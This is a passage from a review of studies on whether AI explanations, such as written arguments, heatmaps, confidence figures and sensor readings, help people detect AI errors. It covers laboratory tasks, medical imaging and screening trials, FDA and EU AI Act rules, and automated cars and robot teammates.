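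The LSAT result is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. They had listed Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations among those that do not allow checking, so explanations for the same kind of question should not have helped Cohen and colleagues' students. But ChatGPT-5 described in a sentence or two how each of the four options related to the argument. A student could compare these comments with the short passage and reject the ones that didn't match it. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues' expert explanations for wrong options were written to support those options, which would make an error harder to see.

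Fok and Weld had suggested that covering every option could matter. They argued that if the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, showing a route to the recommended exit proves little, but showing the best routes to all three lets someone compare them. This is one possible explanation for the LSAT result. Cohen and colleagues point out that written explanations may also suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Their two tasks used different AI systems, and the quality of the explanations may have differed. A direct test would give students the same LSAT questions with comments on either one option or all four, and measure how long checking took.

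There is some evidence that covering several options is not enough. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the AI's two most likely answers to difficult questions, with a brief explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. The study had no group that saw the two answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

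### Persuasive explanations

Language models can argue for an answer as forcefully as a user or developer wants. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this affects decisions. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. Their 320 participants read descriptions of real people and predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Each participant made 20 predictions with advice from the language model GPT-4o.

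Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The model generated its prediction before its explanation, and the persuasive versions differed only in the instruction about style. The researchers expected accuracy to fall and reliance to rise as the explanations became more persuasive.

Accuracy did not change significantly. Explanations increased reliance on the AI, but not in the expected order. Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase, and the effect seemed to fade with the most extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Removing persuasive language may therefore not be enough to prevent overreliance.

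In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong, which helps explain why accuracy didn't improve even though the AI was right about seven times in ten. People who saw only a prediction were better at telling good advice from bad. About 30% of them beat the AI's accuracy, compared with 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, though these differences could be due to chance.

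Fok and Weld's account implies no gain here. A participant who reads that a student has few absences and studies for eight hours a week can check those facts against the description, but she cannot check whether the student passed, and the prediction may be wrong even if all the reasons are true. The experiment tested only sincere arguments for the AI's actual prediction, delivered once, so it does not show what a model could achieve by deliberately deceiving someone or rebutting her objections.

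### Making users answer first

If people accept advice too readily, a designer can make them think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such measures, called cognitive forcing, including making people wait for the AI's suggestion or commit to an answer first. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something healthier. The AI was simulated, and its suggestions were right 75% of the time.

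| Choosing the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice with a plain explanation | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the error recovery rate, r, but people who had never seen the wrong advice still did much better. Accuracy across all the meals rose by only 1 point. With p at 0.75, the 19-point gain in r should have added almost 5 points. The formula implies that most of this benefit was lost because people adopted the AI's right answers about 5 percentage points less often.

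Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on which errors do more harm. If accepting a wrong answer is dangerous and rejecting a right one only wastes time, a higher r may justify a lower a. But forcing doesn't always raise r. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

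People may also become less aware of their own uncertainty once they see an answer. The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when it was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI, but they were still less willing to admit ignorance than people who had received no advice.

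Answering first also gives people an answer to defend. When the AI contradicted students in Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment, those least confident in their own answer switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, while the most confident did so only 35.9% of the time. This helps if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it leads them to reject good advice.

Another approach is to ask for human judgement only when the AI is unsure. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to their visual puzzles would have been using the AI's answer when its top probability led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than with any form of support they tested on the puzzles. They reused answers the students had already given, so nobody had worked under this arrangement.

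Xu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on a wider range of questions and found a much smaller gain. Choosing between human and AI answers according to confidence produced 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's stated confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

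## Diagnostic tools used by clinicians

Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, clinicians have years of training and can harm a patient by following bad advice. They should be among the people most able to use an AI's reasons to catch its mistakes. Many of the tools now available to them read medical images. These tools have no written rules, so they can't print the rule behind a conclusion as MYCIN could. Their developers usually explain the results with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that most affected the result.

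### From an X-ray to a diagnosis and a heatmap

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across this grid. A filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, and the sum is high wherever the pixels match a certain pattern, such as an edge. Later layers apply more filters to these results to detect larger, more complex patterns. The network learns these patterns during training rather than having them chosen by a person. An algorithm runs the network on thousands of images with known diagnoses and repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce its errors.

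The last filters produce coarse maps of the image, each showing how strongly one pattern appears in each area. For example, a tiny network might have only two patterns, A and B, whose maps divide a chest X-ray into quarters. Its pneumonia score might be four times the average of A's map minus twice the average of B's map.

| Part of the image | A | B | 4 × A − 2 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −4 |
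| Top right | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score is 2. A standard formula turns this into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and the clinician sees "pneumonia, 88%". The last column shows how much each quarter raised or lowered the score. To make a heatmap, the software discards the negative values and colours the rest, so the bottom left turns red, the bottom right turns yellow and the top half stays grey.

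Real networks combine hundreds or thousands of patterns, often in more complicated ways. Grad-CAM handles these networks by using gradients to estimate the weights (the 4 and the −2 in the example). Gradients measure how much the score would change if a value in a map changed slightly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, among which Grad-CAM is the most common heatmap method. Another method, SmoothGrad, calculates gradients for the pixels of the image itself. It averages the gradients from several copies of the image, each with random noise added, to get a cleaner heatmap.

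The heatmap in the example correctly shows that the bottom left of the X-ray raised the score most, but it doesn't show what pattern A is. A could be the haziness of an infected lung or the outline of a tube that doctors tend to insert in very sick patients. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrates this problem with a photograph of a husky and two almost identical heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that the network had recognised a dog's face.

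*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a heatmap can mislead a doctor. Suppose the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, and the dermatologist finds a feature there that is typical of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She will assume that the network used that feature. But the same area may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and networks have learned to associate both with cancer. The heatmap would look the same whichever of these the network used, so she may take it as support for a conclusion that the network reached for a bad reason.

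### A biased model whose fault was visible

A heatmap should be more useful when it highlights something plainly irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

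Each participant assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps with the predictions. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but is not evidence of pneumonia.

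Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with each kind of help, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost to the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study does not rule out some benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than without AI.

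Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the fault to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and had expected participants to stop relying on it. They may have kept relying on it partly because the heatmap was hard to interpret. To see the fault, a clinician had to know that the colours showed what influenced the prediction, notice that they lay over bone, and realise that bone should not matter. She also had to guess the connection with age, which a heatmap cannot show. Even then she would know only that the prediction had a poor basis, and an 85-year-old may well have pneumonia anyway. She would still have to make the diagnosis herself after seeing a wrong answer that could influence her.

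The participants were generalists who took an online survey, and they were younger than the average clinician. Radiologists, who read X-rays routinely, might have understood the heatmaps better.

### Specialists reading brain scans and moles

A study of neurosurgeons suggests that specialist knowledge is not enough. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons and trainees to read 25 brain scans from patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. The participants had to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they first answered alone, and could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing a heatmap.

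The researchers took unusual care to choose a faithful explanation method, comparing 16 heatmap methods by how accurately each reflected the network's decision process and selecting the best, SmoothGrad. Participants' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's answer, then to 88.5% when they saw the heatmap, though the second rise could easily have been due to chance. The AI's own accuracy on these scans was 88.0%. Participants changed their minds only when they disagreed with the AI, so they improved mostly by agreeing with it more often.

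Jin and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a wrong answer. Participants also rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In the published examples, the heatmap for one wrong answer averaged 6.65 and the heatmap for one correct answer averaged 3.13, so a doctor who trusted the AI more when its heatmap looked sensible would have been misled in both cases.

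If heatmaps fall short because they don't name what they highlight, a tool that names it should work better. Chanda and colleagues built one for melanoma. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles with the features that supported each diagnosis, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The network learned to detect these features and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Doctors saw a written list of the detected features and an outline around each one on the image. The tool used the listed features to calculate its diagnosis, so in this respect it resembled MYCIN more than an ordinary classifier.

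The 116 clinicians in the study averaged 66.2% accuracy without AI, 72.3% when they saw only its diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw the explanation. The difference between seeing and not seeing the explanation was not significant. However, with explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by 18%. They also agreed with its wrong diagnoses slightly more often (67.9% versus 63%), though this could be chance. The explanations included the AI's level of certainty, but clinicians trusted its uncertain diagnoses just as much as its confident ones.

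A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025), had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images twice, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. Because everyone saw the explanations in the second round, some of the gain may have come from looking at the images again, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly.

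The researchers suggest several reasons for the change, including a more accurate classifier and fewer questions to answer. They also showed dermatologists only the feature the AI had detected with most confidence, whereas the earlier tool had listed every feature, even doubtful ones. This made the new explanation quicker to check, because the dermatologist only had to decide whether one outlined spot showed the feature.

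The improved tool was arguably less faithful than the original. To train it on images without feature labels, the researchers gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the features, so it no longer inferred the diagnosis from the features it reported. This agrees with Fok and Weld's view that checking matters more than faithfulness for a single decision.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

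Language models can give a full argument for a diagnosis rather than only name a feature. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist read the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a short description and one or more scans, and typed a diagnosis for each, making 2,020 assessments in all. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

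| Format | AI's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation. Only the gain of 12.2 points was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also outperformed those who saw only a diagnosis by 7.2 points (p = 0.040), but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills (p = 0.081).

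Another problem with the comparison is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed p in the accuracy formula as well as the explanation. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 diagnoses right instead of 15. That extra correct diagnosis could add up to 5 points to the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice, which is most of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this second test excludes the cases on which AI support made the most difference. It also leaves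 fewer cases, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors, but their figures support this only when it is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as when they saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by giving radiologists more correct diagnoses and making them more willing to accept them. The AI working alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

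The list's poor results are surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. In the laboratory, the explanations for the LSAT questions also covered every option, but the right answer was always among those options.

### What 51 studies of medical images found

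Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI tools for medical images. Of these studies, 37 included heatmaps or similar displays. The median number of participants was 10, and the reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias.

| What the study measured | Studies measuring it directly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
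| Whether clinicians found the tool useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

Few studies tested whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors, and the results on this question were the weakest. In one of the six studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases it had deliberately been made to get wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. The reviewers also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists that fell outside their criteria because people had designed its explanations by hand. Heatmaps did not make those radiologists less reliant on incorrect suggestions.

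The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the studies compared an AI and its explanation with no AI at all, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues identified. For example, the reviewers count the neurosurgery study as positive, although its heatmaps added almost nothing.

They are more hopeful about explanations that show similar past cases, or that show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different diagnosis. Both prompt the clinician to compare alternatives. In one study of 16 readers, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the largest experiment supporting such explanations measured mainly trust, satisfaction and understanding, and its 118 participants were not medical experts. Explanations that refer to clinical features also did well, including for melanoma in 2025, but again mostly in small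 studies.

Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with heatmaps to read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, at three centres, doctors became significantly more accurate when they used a tool that graded narrowed neck arteries.

### Explanation or validation

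Two opposite conclusions are possible from this evidence. Rudin concludes that developers should build transparent models for high-stakes decisions rather than leave doctors to make do with explanations of black boxes. She argues that any explanation simpler than the network must sometimes disagree with it, because otherwise the explanation could replace the network. She also denies that transparent models have to be less accurate, especially for data such as age and blood pressure, where each number already means something. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a new image with examples from training and base the diagnosis on the similarities.

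A transparent model would show the dermatologist what it had used to make a prediction, but that would not necessarily help her reject its mistakes. In a small study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, six clinicians saw features and example images from a model designed to be understandable, and they became more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that AI should meet the same standard as drugs, which is careful testing to show that they work for a particular purpose, rather than an explanation of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still cannot fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but turned out to be useless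 or harmful. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar view in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They think current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision, and they recommend thorough validation, including on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data.

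Chanda and colleagues accept the need for validation but reply that doctors also need grounds for trusting a tool, and that better explanations could supply them. The disagreement is partly about what a doctor can do with a validated accuracy figure. The figure is the same for every case, so she can't use it to tell whether the tool is wrong about the patient in front of her. In principle, she could use an explanation to do that, but explanations have rarely made this possible in experiments so far. Until they do, she loses little by not having one.

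Validation can also miss a model's reliance on an unreliable predictor. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die, and one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. The model could pass a test on other patients from the same hospital, where priests did visit the dying, and then fail when the pattern of visits changed. Someone had to inspect the model to discover this, but that person need not be the bedside doctor. Developers and independent evaluators have time to examine thousands of predictions, so they could have detected the bias in Jabbour's models more easily than a clinician who saw three patients.

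### A trial of AI in breast cancer screening

London's standard requires large randomised trials with outcomes that matter to patients, and AI tools have rarely been tested in one. One exception is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to ordinary screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

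The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

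Other results favoured the AI more clearly. Screening with it detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and epocrates reports that both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. (Despite that headline, the rate of interval cancers was slightly lower with AI.)

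MASAI is strong evidence that doctors can use an AI safely without knowing how it reaches its conclusions. In addition to a score, however, the software gave radiologists marks on the mammogram showing suspicious findings, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. Like a heatmap, such a mark shows where something is but not why it looks like cancer. In screening, though, the location is much of what the radiologist needs. She can look at the spot and use her own training to decide whether it is a tumour, which is far less work than searching the whole image.

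The marks could not help in the same way when the software missed a tumour. The tumour would have no mark, and the mammogram might also get a low risk score and so only one reader. An explanation of the score would not reveal a tumour that the software had not detected. The interval cancer rate is reassuring because it would have risen if such misses had been common, and only a trial could have provided that evidence.

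The trial cannot show how much the marks contributed, because every radiologist in the AI group had them. It also tested only one combination of software, radiologists and rules for second readings, in one country's screening programme. A hospital with different equipment or a different population would need its own evidence, and any hospital might need new evidence after a software update.

### When American law requires a reviewable basis

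Regulators have not chosen between explanation and validation. In the United States, whether clinicians can review a program's reasoning helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says that software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
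- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The first condition excludes every image classifier described above, so no heatmap, however good, can exempt such a tool from regulation. A modern version of MYCIN would have a better claim to exemption because it would work from typed findings and could print its rules. But the FDA is wary of software for urgent decisions, since a doctor treating a severe infection may have no time to review those rules.

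The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains how the agency applies the four conditions. The 2022 version said that software should offer a list of options, and that a program giving one specific recommendation would generally count as a device. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed this, saying that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Spitzer and colleagues' results give the change some support, since the radiologists they studied were much more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list than one presented alone.

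The new guidance keeps the requirement for independent review. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical validation. Doctors would therefore receive some of what Rudin wants and some of what London wants. But the guidance assumes that doctors will not rely too much on a recommendation if they can review its basis, and the clinical experiments give little support for that assumption.

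### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires transparency from systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI in medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires these systems to be designed so that a hospital can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of patients. They must also describe any technical features that provide information relevant to explaining the output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not clearly require the system to give a reason for each diagnosis.

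Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system if necessary. That person must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These requirements are closer to what the experiments measured, because they concern what a clinician can do with the tool rather than what the tool displays. A developer could test this as Jabbour and colleagues did, by giving clinicians some wrong predictions and counting how many they reject. The Act does not require such a test, and a developer might instead add a heatmap and a warning. Ud Din and colleagues object to rules that treat explanation as a safety measure in itself, because they found no evidence that just any explanation makes a tool safer.

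Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The EU postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which these articles would no longer apply to them directly. Any similar requirements would then come from the law on medical devices.

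## Automated cars and robot teammates

A driver whose car suddenly brakes by itself has no time to check the decision the way a radiologist can recheck a scan if a program's finding seems doubtful, because at 65 miles an hour the car travels 29 metres every second. Drivers and people who work with robots also have a greater need to predict what the agent will do next. Someone who expects a robot arm to stay still may reach across its path, and a driver who wrongly expects her car to stop may not brake in time.

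Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, warn that when a robot doesn't explain its behaviour, users make up their own explanation, and a wrong guess can put them in danger. They reviewed 62 papers on agents and robots that explain their behaviour, and found that many offered only concepts, lacked an evaluation or dealt with fairly simple scenarios.

### A car that brakes by itself

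Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested spoken messages in a driving simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. Sixty-four university students drove a 12-kilometre course on which debris or a jaywalking pedestrian sometimes appeared without warning, and the car then braked automatically. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and the rest heard no message.

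The researchers recorded six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed significantly in only one, how often drivers ran over the edge of the road. Those who heard only "Car is braking" did so 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. But among drivers who weren't told the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference.

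The experiment therefore suggests that announcing an action without a reason can make people drive worse, but it doesn't show that "Obstacle ahead" is safer than silence. Koo and colleagues think "Car is braking" made drivers believe the car had taken charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job.

Drivers who heard the full message drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings, while drivers liked the reason alone best. Koo and colleagues attribute the negative feelings to the amount of information. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes less than one second and the full message takes nearly three, so the full message would still have been playing after the car began to brake.

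The study was small, with drivers aged 18 to 27 in a simulator that didn't move, and it checked six measures, which makes a chance finding more likely. The car also braked only for real hazards, so drivers never had a reason to overrule it, and the study doesn't show whether explanations help people catch an agent's mistakes. The results still raise a difficulty for Rosenfeld and Richardson's view that an agent with full control need not explain itself. The car had full control of the emergency braking, but what drivers heard about the braking affected how they steered.

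### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, studied an agent that did make mistakes. They recruited people online to search a simulated foreign town with a robot scout, and analysed results from 140 of them. Each person carried out three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building for chemical weapons and armed gunmen and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

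The robot chose its recommendations by solving a partially observable Markov decision problem, a standard model for planning with unreliable sensors. It updated the probability of each possible danger after every sensor reading, then chose the recommendation with the best expected result, weighing its teammate's health against the time lost. As in MYCIN, templates turned the program's values into English, so the explanations were faithful to its calculations.

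Half of the robot's versions always gave correct recommendations. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of their recommendations was wrong. Some participants received only the recommendation. For others, the robot added either its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

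| Message | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 4.31 |
| With confidence | 97.1% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 6.15 |
| With sensor readings | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 6.07 |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure in the table except the share of recommendations followed. People who saw either explanation were also more accurate than the robot, whose accuracy was about 83%, while those who saw only the recommendation were less accurate than the robot.

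The accuracy formula helps explain the gain. With only two options, a user follows the agent in p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r) of all cases. Combining this with the share of correct decisions gives values for a and r, which are approximate because people who restarted a mission encountered some buildings more than once. Adding the robot's confidence raised a, the share of good advice people accepted, from about 78% to 96%, and r, the share of bad advice they rejected, from about 43% to 72%.

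The confidence figure helped because "safe" left out information the person needed. Suppose the team loses ten minutes if the person dies and one minute if she wears the gear. The gear is then worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the robot reports with 67% confidence that an office is safe, she should put the gear on. The faulty robot's confidence was lower when its microphone picked up something its camera had missed, so low confidence often coincided with errors.

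A designer could also build this rule into the robot, so that it recommends the gear whenever it is unsure. That would raise p without any explanation. But the person might know something the designer did not about how bad an injury or a delay would be, such as that she is already injured or that time is running out.

An accurate explanation could still fail to help people. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports an earlier round in which the faulty robot gave readings from only its chemical sensor and camera. People who received this explanation completed 43.0% of their missions, no better than with the recommendation alone. They might learn that the camera was unreliable, but without microphone readings they could not tell whether there was a gunman in the next building.

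When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference. People who saw its confidence made slightly fewer correct decisions than those who saw only its recommendation (87.8% versus 93.4%). This gap could be due to chance, or a figure such as 78% may have given people a reason to doubt good advice.

The gains with the faulty robot are large, but the groups with explanations had only 18 and 19 people. For the fuller analysis of 202 participants, the researchers excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all from groups with explanations. If those who gave up were doing badly, leaving them out made the explanations look better. Participants also sat safely at a computer with time to read, unlike someone standing outside a real building.

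### Three levels of transparency

The robot's confidence and its sensor readings are different kinds of information, and a designer has to choose among many more. A widely used guide is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces it to Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness. In Endsley's account, a pilot has to perceive the aircraft around her, understand what they are doing, and predict what they will do next. Chen's model applies these steps to an agent:

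- Level 1 covers the agent's goal, its current state and what it proposes to do.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints and trade-offs it considered.
- Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested displays based on these levels. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. They completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and how well it could cover the area. The third also showed uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect speed.

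The agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intentions. Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted the agent's right recommendations and rejected its wrong ones. Some of the figures below are calculated from the differences she reports, and the last column applies the accuracy formula with p = 0.625.

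| Display | Right recommendations accepted (a) | Wrong recommendations rejected (r) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Reasons improved both kinds of decision, while information about uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no heavier workload with the more detailed displays.

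These results are much better than those for heatmaps in medicine, probably because the participants had information they could use to judge the agent's reasons. If an agent recommends a boat for its speed, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that the commander cares most about staying hidden, the operator can see that the agent has given speed too much weight. A doctor rarely has such direct information for judging a coloured patch on an X-ray. The agent was also wrong unusually often. At the same rates of acceptance and rejection, the operator and agent together would not outperform an agent that was right more than about 88% of the time.

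More information has not always helped. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy and an agent sometimes suggested a new route. People accepted fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as "Dense Fog". Much of this benefit disappeared when the display also showed the time of the fog report. The time was relevant, since fog can clear, but people had to work out for themselves how it should affect their decision.

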